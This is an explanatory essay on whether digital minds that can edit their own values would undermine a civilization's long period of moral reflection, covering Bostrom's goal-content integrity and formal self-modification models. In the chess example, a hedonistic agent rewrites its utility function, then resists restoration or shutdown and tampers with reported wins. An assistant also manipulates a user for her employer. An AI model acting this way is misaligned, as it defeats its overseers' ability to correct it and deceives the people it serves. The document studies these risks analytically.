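# Digital minds that can edit their own values, and whether a period of moral reflection could survive them

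## What is a period of reflection, and why does self-editing matter to it?

The long reflection is a proposed stage in the history of a civilization. After making itself safe from catastrophe, the civilization would spend a long time, perhaps thousands of years, working out what is worth wanting before it took any large, irreversible step. The usual example is settling other star systems. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, gave the idea its present form. Ord presented it in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill discussed it in interviews from 2018 onward and, in a somewhat different form, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

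Both pictures more or less assume that the people reflecting change their minds as people do now: slowly, with effort, and at least partly because someone gave them a reason. That assumption may not hold, because by the time a civilization can settle the stars, many of its members may be digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, and such a mind might be able to change what it wants directly. Here, a value edit means a deliberate, direct change that a mind makes to its own final values, the things it wants for their own sake. If such edits are easy, a civilization could finish its reflection with new values without knowing whether it had learned anything.

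### What has to be safe first, and what the waiting is for

In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the long reflection, and then starts building the future it has settled on. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or inescapable dystopia. Existential security means that such risk is low and stays low.

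It does not have to be zero. The forum essay *what is existential security* reproduces Ord's arithmetic on this. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time it has survived so far. Suppose instead that it cut the risk by a tenth each century. The chance of getting through every century to come would then be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

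A civilization can stay fairly safe forever without ever being perfectly safe, provided the risk keeps falling or, according to the essay, reaches an extremely low level and stays there.

Ord argues for reflecting before settling space because humanity may be unable to revise its choices about what to do with the universe (80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). MacAskill explains how this could happen in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely, and their values will persist there too. He also thinks this could happen early, because sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way,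 and to the galaxies beyond it, would probably take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

Past moral errors are another reason for a period of reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues, points out that settlers a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and settlers sixty years ago might have spread segregation. Settlers today might spread factory farming. Less obvious errors could also have high stakes. Totalism, a leading theory of population ethics, measures a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If a billion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, totalism scores that world at plus one billion and the critical-level theory scores it at minus one billion. A civilization that filled galaxies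 with such lives would have done something very good or very bad, depending on the answer to a question that philosophers have not settled.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the conversation should track the truth and reach the kind of consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power at the time. He grants that some disagreements may prove intractable, in which case the aim becomes the best compromise available. He gives no fixed length, while MacAskill has spoken of tens of thousands of years and once of a million. *For A Deep Reflection* expects it to take far less time, because AI systems might eventually do more useful thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It also reports that Ord never meant the proposal to be exact.

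In his book, MacAskill instead treats lock-in as the main danger. Lock-in is a state in which a civilization's values or institutions can no longer be changed for a very long time, and his remedy is a society that keeps exploring. A reviewer in Prospect took the key to be a commitment to broad dispositions such as reason, reflection and empathy, rather than to any particular sexual, political or religious morality. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic, interprets the remedy in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* as a call for a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. MacAskill still holds the underlying view. In February 2026, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that we should not aim at any specific utopia, because we don't know enough about the best future and today's best guesses may contain errors we can't yet see.

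While a civilization waits, it stays exposed to any dangers it has failed to remove and forgoes the good it could have done. MacAskill replies that even a million years is very short compared with the roughly hundred trillion years for which stars will burn.

One objection to the whole scheme, reported in the reference entry *Long reflection*, is that reaching safety would itself require making many of the irreversible decisions people hoped to postpone. We can set aside this and other objections for now and suppose that the civilization is safe and has all the time it wants. We still need to ask what kind of minds are doing the thinking.

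### Minds that run as software

A digital mind can be an upload or an AI agent. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Nobody has uploaded a person. Developers build and train an AI agent rather than copying it from a particular brain. Uploads and AI agents get their values from different sources, but if both run on computers, much the same operations become possible on both.

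Copying is the simplest operation on a digital mind. The mind is a body of data, so duplicating the data creates a second mind with the same memories and wants. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload himself and staff the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Pausing means halting the computation and storing its state, so that the mind resumes later with no sense of a gap. Running fast means giving the computation more or quicker hardware. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year, which is one reason a "long" reflection might look short from outside.

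Restoring an earlier state means loading an old copy. In MacAskill's example, a government builds an AI to enforce a constitution, stores the original, and periodically reloads it to check whether successors that have kept learning still have their original goals.

The most important operation here is altering a preference directly, which Forethought's essay describes as changing the neural weights or code that hold a digital person's beliefs and preferences. The essay adds that someone must understand the mind well enough to know what to change. Copying, pausing and restoring a mind don't require this understanding, just as you can duplicate a file without being able to read it. An early upload might therefore spend a long time able to copy herself perfectly but unable to find, among billions of connections, the ones that make her care about animals. If she tried to edit them anyway, she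 might damage something else. No one knows how long after copying, pausing and restoring became possible precise editing would follow.

MacAskill thinks precise editing might eventually be possible for biological people too, through changes to the brain and its chemistry. Digital minds are the clearest case, and probably the first.

### Four ways to stop caring about animals

Values already change for many reasons, and a period of reflection would be pointless if nobody's values could change, so it helps to distinguish the ways this can happen. Suppose Ines, an upload, has for years given a tenth of her income to sanctuaries for farm animals. By the end of the year, she gives nothing and feels nothing about it.

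She may have met an argument. Someone put it to her that suffering matters only in a being that can form plans for its own life, and that hens cannot. She looked for a flaw, asked people who disagreed, found no reply that satisfied her, and gradually lost the concern. (If she had learned only that hens do not suffer, that would be a smaller change. She would still care about suffering, and would have revised a belief about where it occurs. In practice people often cannot say which of their concerns are final and which rest on some belief about the world, so the line is hard to draw from the inside.)

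Experience could also have caused the change. Ines might have spent ten years in a simulated city with no animals, where her concern for them slowly faded. If she had spent those years working on a farm, she might have learned things about hens that no argument would have taught her, and ended up caring more or less than before. Experience can change values by teaching something or by letting a concern fade, and Ines may not know which happened to her.

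Outside influence is different because someone else chooses the view a person ends up with. Ines's employer sells meat. It gave her an assistant that learned which jokes and flattering comparisons worked on her, and over some months the assistant changed her mind. She can list reasons for her new view, but the assistant chose them because they would persuade her, and it would have found others if her employer had wanted the opposite result.

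Alternatively, Ines made a value edit. She opened a record of her own preferences, found the weight that represented her concern about animals, and set it to zero. Perhaps the concern made her miserable, or perhaps she was bored. If she had no reason to think the new values were better than the old ones, this was a change by fiat, the term used in the rest of the discussion for a value edit made by decision alone.

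In all four stories Ines ends up with the same values, and someone who examined only the finished mind might find no difference. The stories differ in what the change depended on. If the argument had been bad and Ines had been thinking well, the first change would not have happened, but the edit would have gone through whatever the truth about hens. So the history of a value matters to a civilization that wants to learn from its own reflection. If a million people each came to a view by checking an argument, their agreement is some evidence for the view, which it would not be if each of them had just typed in a zero.

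The routes can also combine, and combinations will probably be more common than pure cases. Ines might accept the argument, notice that she still feels a pang whenever she sees a hen, and edit the pang away so that her feelings match her judgment. Or she might make the edit because of pressure from others. MacAskill expects strong social pressure on people to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever views their community condemns. So a log would have to record why Ines edited herself, not just that she did, for anyone to tell whether she had done something wrong.

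### What has slowed things down until now

Human values do change, sometimes greatly, but several things hold back the pace.

People share most of their genetic inheritance, and with it many wants, such as food, warmth, company, approval and some sense of fairness. Cultures build very different moralities on these wants, but the wants change only over many generations, and they tend to pull a culture back when fashion has taken it too far from them. Culture also changes slowly because a new moral view has to spread from person to person, through upbringing, argument and example, and winning over each person takes effort.

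People also cannot change their own motives directly, for example by deciding to stop wanting sugar. MacAskill lists the tools that people do have (changing their friends, changing what they read and watch, meditation, drugs) and calls them clumsy. The popularity of appetite-suppressing drugs suggests that many people would use better tools if they had them.

Digital minds lose these brakes to different degrees. An AI agent never had the genetic base, though training on human writing may give it some imitation of one. An upload starts with it because the copied brain carries those drives, but they are now data, like the rest of the upload's mind. Culture stops changing slowly when minds run fast and copy themselves, because a value held by one mind can spread to a million in an afternoon without anyone being persuaded. Direct access to motives removes the remaining brake, and this is the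 largest loss because it also lets a mind undo its inherited drives.

Mortality has kept values from lasting, rather than from changing, because the powerful die and their successors want other things. MacAskill borrows the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die off, and wonders whether morality does the same. Digital minds need not die, and people who can design their successors can choose what those successors will want. With the brakes on changing values also lost, values become much easier both to change and to make permanent. A civilization's values could drift for a century and then become fixed, whatever they happened to be at that point.

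The drift could be hard to notice. A society might edit its values in small steps, with everyone's agreement, and keep 99% of the previous values at each step. If the losses compound, about 13% of the original values remain after two hundred steps. Each generation of editors would have approved its own step after thinking about it, yet the people at the start would reject the outcome. Loyal AI advisers might not help. An adviser that serves whatever people currently want would serve their edited wants after each edit, and its advice would help shape the next edit, with nothing to steer the process back towards the original values.

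It is unclear how likely this is, because the 99% figure is invented and nobody has observed such a society. The editing might stop once people had removed a few traits that suit modern life badly, such as a readiness to dehumanize strangers. A capable adviser might also foresee the drift and warn against it, and people might listen. Humans don't seem to guard their final values in the way some say a rational mind would, by refusing to change them because its later self would then stop serving them. Many religious people sincerely want to want better things than they do, and would welcome such a change. The argument therefore shows that runaway drift is possible and that no known force would reliably prevent it, but not that it will happen.

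### Where this leaves the reflection

The most direct problem for Ord's and MacAskill's proposal is change by fiat. A society could hold its thousand years of discussion, and whoever edited themselves soonest or copied themselves most often could still decide the outcome.

Even a mind that edits its values only for reasons will have some bad reasons to do so. Wants that are easy to satisfy are more pleasant to have, and Ines would be happier, richer and better liked at work if she stopped caring about hens. Convenient values, which a mind adopts because they are easy to satisfy, profitable or welcome to others, have always been tempting, but the difficulty of changing values has so far given people some protection.

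Ines could prevent such an edit by sealing her concern for animals so that no whim, employer or clever assistant could change it, but then a sound argument that she was wrong could not change it either. MacAskill gives a less sympathetic example of the same mechanism, in which a zealot makes himself unshakeably certain of his religion, so that no evidence can ever count against it.

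## Would a rational mind change its own final values?

According to a well-known argument, a mind that reasons well would want to protect its final values, whatever they were. Ines can foresee that if she stopped caring about hens, she would stop paying for their sanctuaries. She cares about hens now, so she has a reason not to edit out that concern. If most digital minds reasoned like this, they would rarely change their final values by fiat. A civilization trying to reflect would then have the opposite problem, because its members might not let anything change what they want.

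### The case for leaving your values alone

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A system that pursues goals has reason to study and improve itself. As it does so, it will clarify its goals and come to represent them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher the better the outcome fits the goals. Omohundro concluded that almost all such systems would protect this function from modification, though he also discussed exceptions that would want to modify theirs.

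Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term goal-content integrity for the same idea, that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final values unchanged so that its later self still serves them. He avoids the word "drive" because he means a reason that need not come with an urge, like the reason most people have to file a tax return.

Bostrom states the argument in two sentences. With the steps written out, it runs:

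1. The mind wants something for its own sake, and at least part of what it wants lies in the future.
2. Whether that comes about depends partly on what the mind does later.
3. What the mind does later depends on what it wants later.
4. So what it wants now is more likely to come about if it goes on wanting it.
5. A mind has an instrumental reason to do whatever makes the things it wants now more likely.
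6. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final values.

This reasoning applies whatever the mind values, whether compassion or counting the grains of sand on a beach, which is why Bostrom expects minds with very different values to share this concern.

Some steps can fail. A mind that cares only about this afternoon has no reason to preserve its values until tomorrow, and neither does one that knows it is about to lose all influence. Step 5 is also open to question because, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Making the goal more probable is only one such account.

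The argument also gives the mind only a reason to keep its final goals, which other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom himself lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. For instance, others may refuse to deal with it as it is. The argument does not cover goals that are only means to something else. Ines, for example, should drop a sanctuary as soon as she learns that it wastes her money.

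Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, is in a sense more basic than survival. This sounds wrong for humans only because we usually value survival for its own sake. A software mind that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy. If a second copy of Ines would keep up the donations, the first could accept deletion for the hens' sake and still refuse an edit that made both copies indifferent to the hens.

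He also grants that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests this may be because we don't know precisely what they are. This makes the argument weaker when applied to uploads, which start out with human motives and the same uncertainty about them.

### Which values judge the future, and who acts in it?

In his argument, Bostrom assumes that a mind judges its future by its current values and can foresee what a changed self would do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which either assumption can be false.

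In the model, the agent acts at each step t and the environment returns an observation. Each action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function u<sub>t+1</sub> that it will have at the next step. It can always choose to keep its current one. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, because the agent multiplies their scores by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after any possible history. Changing the utility function also changes the agent's policy, because the agent will then pursue different things.

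To choose an action, the agent adds up the scores it expects from then on. The total depends on whether the agent scores the future with its present utility function or the one it will have by then, and on whether it expects to follow its present policy or whatever policy its edits have installed. The three agents in the paper handle these two choices as follows.

| Agent | Which utility function judges a future step? | Which policy does it expect to act then? |
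|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one (the result is the same with the future one) |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one its edits install |

In symbols, write h<sub>k</sub> for everything that has happened up to and including step k. Write E<sub>old</sub> for an expectation on which the present policy goes on acting, and E<sub>new</sub> for one on which each newly installed policy takes over in turn. The three totals are then:

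- Hedonistic: E<sub>old</sub>[ u<sub>t+1</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γ u<sub>t+2</sub>(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ² u<sub>t+3</sub>(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + … ]
- Ignorant: E<sub>old</sub>[ u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γ u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ² u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + … ]
- Realistic: E<sub>new</sub>[ u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γ u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ² u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + … ]

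Ines could reason in three ways about editing out her concern for hens. A hedonistic Ines would ask how satisfied she will be afterwards, judged by her new values. An ignorant Ines would care about the hens but assume that her donations will continue after the edit. A realistic Ines would expect to stop donating, and would count that as a loss because she cares about hens now.

### A chess player that can rewrite itself

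Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives the state of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is the reward. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

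Some invented figures show how the three agents would treat this command. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that honest play earns an average of 0.6 a step. Counting from the move after the command, an agent that leaves itself alone can expect

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

The hedonistic agent judges the edited future by the edited function, which gives 1 at every step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 is more than 6, the agent types the command.

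The realistic agent notices that a player who scores every position at 1 has no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, or even a legal move to an illegal one. Suppose such play earns 0.05 in real reward per step. The realistic agent still judges by real reward, so it values the edited future at 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 and does not use the command.

The ignorant agent also judges by real reward, but it expects to keep playing as it does now whichever function it has. It therefore expects a reward of 6 with or without the edit, so it might or might not type the command. If it did, it would actually get 0.5.

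| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Does not edit |

The hedonistic agent may become dangerous after it changes its utility function, because all it still needs to do is prevent anyone from restoring the old one. In the worst case, it cares only about staying in operation so that it can keep enjoying its perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues compare it to a computer virus, which is very simple but survives and can be hard to stop. In a milder case, it does not care whether anyone shuts it down.

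### The three theorems

The chess results don't depend on the figures, because each is an instance of a theorem in the paper. In the theorems, V is the total an agent expects from a policy, and Q is the total it expects from a particular action.

Theorem 14 concerns hedonistic agents. Let u′ be the utility function that gives everything a score of 1, and let π′ be the policy of always installing u′. Then for every policy π and every history h,

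V<sup>he,π</sup>(h) ≤ V<sup>he,π′</sup>(h).

A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. No step can score above 1, so the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), and π′ reaches exactly that total. This holds whatever the agent does in the world, so no fact about the world could give it a reason to prefer its old utility function.

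Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents. Take two policies, π and π̃, that differ only in which edit they make after one particular history h. Then

V<sup>ig,π̃</sup>(h) = V<sup>ig,π</sup>(h).

An ignorant agent is indifferent between any two edits, even if one is harmless and the other ruinous, because its scores don't depend on edits and it expects to act the same way after either one. It may therefore wreck its values by accident.

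Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents. Suppose that the agent's first policy, π<sub>1</sub>, is the best possible one by the realistic standard. Then for every later policy π<sub>t</sub> that it comes to have, and every history h that it actually reaches,

Q<sub>1</sub><sup>re</sup>(h π<sub>t</sub>(h)) = Q<sub>1</sub><sup>re</sup>(h π<sub>1</sub>(h)).

The subscript 1 means that the later agent's actions are judged by the original utility function. By that standard, they are always as good as what the original agent would have done in its place.

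The proof goes step by step, starting from the assumption that the first policy chooses the best action. Suppose that at some later step the agent still chooses as well as the original would, and that it considers installing a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent foresees this and gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing the successor lowers its expected total, if only slightly, compared with keeping the original policy. An agent that chooses the best action will not accept even a slight loss, so its successor must choose well too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

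Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one best policy does not modify itself. That is also true of ignorant agents, which might avoid modifying themselves by luck. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every best policy, including those that break ties at random.

The theorem still allows a realistic agent to edit itself. The agent may, for example, rewrite its code to run faster, so long as it behaves as well as before. Designers could rule out all edits by penalizing them in the utility function, but that would also stop the useful ones, and the theorem shows that the penalty isn't needed.

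Strictly, the theorem protects only the agent's conduct, not its values. A realistic Ines could replace her concern for hens with a love of keeping promises, provided she had promised the sanctuaries a tenth of her income for life and was sure she would still do everything for the hens that she would have done otherwise. The hens would lose nothing, but a civilization studying how many of its members still cared about hens, and why, would have lost part of what it was studying.

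### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 16 depends on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which requires that the agent's utility functions and its beliefs about the world take no account of edits as such. So the agent cannot mind having edited itself, and the world cannot treat it differently for having done so. Real digital minds would probably break both conditions. Ines may want to be someone who cares about animals, apart from what she does for them. Or her concern may make her miserable, so the edit would bring her comfort that she already wants. Others might be able to read her values and reward her for changing them. In any of these cases, her present values could favour or oppose an edit for reasons that the theorem excludes.

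The agent must also know which of its actions would edit it and what its edited self would do. The paper lists this foresight as an assumption to relax in later work. Minds with imperfect foresight could damage themselves while trying to protect themselves.

The theorem also holds only "on-policy", meaning for the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. The chess agent might install a successor that plays disastrously in openings neither of them would ever choose. That is harmless as long as every choice is carried out as intended. But if a hardware fault made the successor play one of those openings, the theorem would not cover what happened next.

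In the model, the agent also chooses its edit separately from what it does in the world, so it can always act without changing its values. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes a case in which acting does change the agent's values. An imaginary agent called Sia repeatedly faces two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left.

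Sia wants to press left, but doing so turns her into a mind that wants to press right. That mind presses right and turns back into the original Sia, who presses left again, so she gets five left presses in ten. To keep her goal, she would have to press right every time and would never get what she wants. Changing her goal is therefore the best way to achieve it. Sia has foresight and judges the future by her present goal, as a realistic agent would. Step 4 in Bostrom's argument is false for her, because she is less likely to achieve her present goal if she keeps it.

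Even where Theorem 16 applies, it protects only the agent's own standard. The realistic chess agent values reward, so it would not object to tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues class that as a separate problem. They also warn that an agent given the wrong utility function would resist correction by its designers, and that some agents meant to learn their values would want to stop learning.

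### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Theorem 16 cannot show that rational minds keep their values. Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present values, and they call it nearly tautological that such an agent does well as judged by those values. Someone who thinks every rational mind would be realistic in this sense still has to explain why.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality, in the sense Bostrom needs, doesn't require an agent to keep its final goals. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, because he holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and so he can't assume that a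 highly intelligent mind has good reasons for its ends. An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal never involves this failure.

In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night, when there is no cake, she considers whether to keep this goal and drops it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. According to the argument, she never failed at the goal while she had it, because she had already dropped it when the cake was offered.

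Some philosophers hold a wide-scope view of means-rationality, which suits this argument. On this view, it is irrational to intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it without intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that a person can become coherent again by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. The entry also reports the objection that these three ways do not seem equally rational. For example, someone who wants to get fit and dislikes exercise should not solve the problem by deciding that exercise is unnecessary.

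In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Rhys Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He claims only that abandoning it is not irrational, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

A critic in the same discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. The critic agrees that Marian does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer wants a blue wall, but argues that her decision not to press the button was a mistake, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she had to keep that goal to get one.

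Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack a necessary means later. They make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because the agent can then fail only at a goal it no longer has. The critic answers that a person can be irrational before she has failed at anything, by refusing a step she knows her present goal requires.

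The critic's argument seems stronger. A dying man might want his daughter to have his house but never get round to signing his will. When the house goes to someone else, he has no goals, so he too never fails at a goal he has at the time. Yet he plainly neglected a means to something he wanted. Southan, Ward and Semler could reply that the missing means was a signature, not the goal itself, so their exception doesn't cover him. But their reason for the exception, that the agent no longer has the goal when the failure comes, applies equally to him. They need another reason for treating Marian differently.

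### How would the agent decide?

Another reply, from a commenter named Petr, imagines two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also changes the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that looks no further than the next step has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its whole life will reject the action that changes its goal, because it would then stop making paperclips. Petr concluded that the timing problem arises only for extremely short-sighted agents. Southan answered that how far ahead an agent looks makes no difference, because his claim is about what means-rationality requires of any agent.

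Another commenter described the problem in terms very close to those of Everitt and colleagues. An agent might score every future state by the values it has at the start, or score each state by the values it has when it gets there. An agent that scores by its starting values protects them, while one that scores by its later values would want to edit itself at once to have goals that are very easy to achieve. The commenter knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

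Southan says he assumes neither kind of agent. On his view, abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, as long as it dissatisfies nothing. But this is hard to turn into a decision rule. Suppose Ronya tries to have as few failures as possible, and a failure counts only if she has the goal at the time. If she is certain to eat the cake on Tuesday, she expects no failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it, so she really is indifferent. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that she will be too ill to eat it, keeping the goal brings an expected 0.1 failures and dropping it brings none, so she drops it. By the same reasoning, she would drop every goal she was not certain of achieving. She would end up much like the hedonistic chess player, although the rule was meant to be neutral.

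Southan and his co-authors do not say that an agent should decide this way, so the example doesn't refute them. But it does show that the absence of any rational requirement doesn't settle what a mind will do, since something in the mind still has to rank its options.

Southan credits a further reply to a commenter named Seth Herd. On this view, a goal is something that steers choices. If I tell my boss that my goal is to finish a report, but I have no inclination to finish it, it isn't much of a goal. A mind with a real goal has some mechanism that estimates how much each option would help to achieve it and favours the options that help most. One option is to abandon the goal, but the mechanism will estimate that this makes achieving the goal less likely, and will steer the mind towards something else. The mind therefore keeps its goal, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational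 to drop it.

Southan allows that some goals might not work like this. He defines a final goal as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and thinks a very alien mind might pursue something for its own sake without caring whether it continues to. Another commenter doubted that anyone knows how to build useful AI systems of that kind. Humans do care whether they keep pursuing at least some of their final goals. In the discussion's example, Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him willing to murder, and his refusal wouldn't have depended on working out what means-rationality requires.

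Well-being also matters for uploads. Southan, Ward and Semler consider a superintelligence that may have no well-being, because Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold for such minds too. If a mind does have well-being, giving up a value can be against its own interests even if it breaks no rule of means-rationality. It can also leave the mind better off, as it might for Ines if the suffering of hens kept her awake at night.

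### Predicting what minds will do

Herd's mechanism is a better basis for prediction than any rule of rationality, but it protects a goal only against changes that the mind considers as options and whose effects it foresees. It doesn't protect against damage, tampering, or changes so gradual that the mind never has to decide about them. In a mind with many final values, which an upload is likely to have, the mechanism may also lead the mind to give up one of them for the sake of the others.

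Gallow has tried to work out how strong the general tendency is. He supposes that we know nothing about what an ideally rational agent wants, treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely to make some choices than others. He finds a bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom conjectured, but none towards survival or acquiring resources. By a bias he means only that the agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to choose some of the alternatives, not that it is more likely than not to preserve them. The random draw is also a poor model of an upload, which gets its desires from a particular human brain, and perhaps of an AI agent that people have trained for a particular job.

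He also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth the effort of pursuing. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take more time than he thinks the money is worth. In the same way, keeping its values may be useful to a mind but not worth much effort. Ines might refuse to set her concern for hens to zero and still decline to pay for backups, locks and yearly checks that would catch a slow decline. So evidence that minds turn down drastic edits would not show that their values are safe from drift.

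The larger predictions that people have drawn from Bostrom's thesis also call for caution. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI agents would seek power and disempower humanity. A much weaker version would be enough to predict that many minds will tend to avoid editing their values, though predicting that a particular mind will never do so requires a good deal more than Bostrom's two sentences.

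Over long periods, fixed values could become common even if few minds set out to prevent change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large population of minds change their values freely, and that each year one in a hundred of those still changing happens to acquire values that lead it to prevent further change. If this protection never failed, about 63% of the minds would have fixed values after a hundred years, and more than 99% after five hundred. If each mind with fixed values also had a one in a hundred chance each year of losing its protection, the share would settle at half. This process does not depend on minds reasoning well, and it would preserve mistaken values as readily as correct ones.

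## What happens when a mind that makes mistakes can edit itself?

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model always chooses the best available action, so it refuses any edit that would set back its goals even slightly. Real minds don't choose that well. Ines might accept an edit that is very slightly bad for the hens because she is tired, or because working out the difference would take more time than it seems worth. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how much harm small errors like this could do in the long run.

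A later paper keeps the earlier model but makes the agent slightly imperfect in four ways. The agent might choose actions a little worse than the best one, have a utility function that differs a little from the correct one, hold slightly wrong beliefs about what will happen next, or discount the future too heavily. The worst-case loss can grow over time only in the first case.

### Making the same mistake forever

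Suppose first that Ines chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, she can never lose more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Over all future steps, her error can make a plan look better or worse than it is by up to ε / (1 − γ) = 1. She might overrate a bad plan by 1 and underrate a good one by 1, and so choose a plan that is worse by

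2ε / (1 − γ) = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.

The limit stays at 2 from the first step to the thousandth. Ines's utility function is slightly wrong, but she chooses perfectly according to it, so she won't install a successor that does worse by it. Her edits therefore don't add to her error, though the error persists.

The same reasoning covers wrong beliefs and the wrong discount factor. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. In one of the paper's examples, an agent scores 1 at each step until its first failure and 0 from then on. One action never fails and the other fails 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both fail 1% of the time, so it may take the risky one every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted total would then be about 33, instead of the 100 it would get from the safe action.

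### How a small tolerance grows

Now suppose Ines has the right utility function and beliefs but chooses imperfectly. At the start, she will accept any plan whose expected total is within ε of the best. Tětek and colleagues call such an agent an ε-optimizer.

Let δ be what her edits will have cost her by step t, counting only from step t onward. At step 1 that loss is a long way off, so she values it at only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ. All we know about her is that she won't accept a cost above ε, so γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ ≤ ε. Dividing by γ<sup>t−1</sup>, and remembering that nobody can lose more than everything, gives the bound on the expected loss:

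δ ≤ min( ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1 / (1 − γ) ).

If ε is zero, the bound is zero at every step, which is Everitt and colleagues' result. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it doubles about every 69 steps:

| Step | Most that imperfect choice can cost | Most that a slightly wrong utility function can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.027 | 2 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 701 | 11 | 2 |
| 801 | 31 | 2 |
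| 918 | 100 | 2 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes very close to this limit. With these figures, it scores a perfect 1 for 917 steps, replacing itself with a new version at each step, and then scores 0 forever. Discounted to the first step, the lost score is 0.99<sup>917</sup> × 100, or just under 0.01. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore agree at the start to become completely useless later.

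They compare this with an agent that has the same tolerance but can't edit itself. At step 918, that agent still chooses within 0.01 of the best option because it still applies its original standard. The agent that edits itself applied that standard to its first choice, but its successors may not share it.

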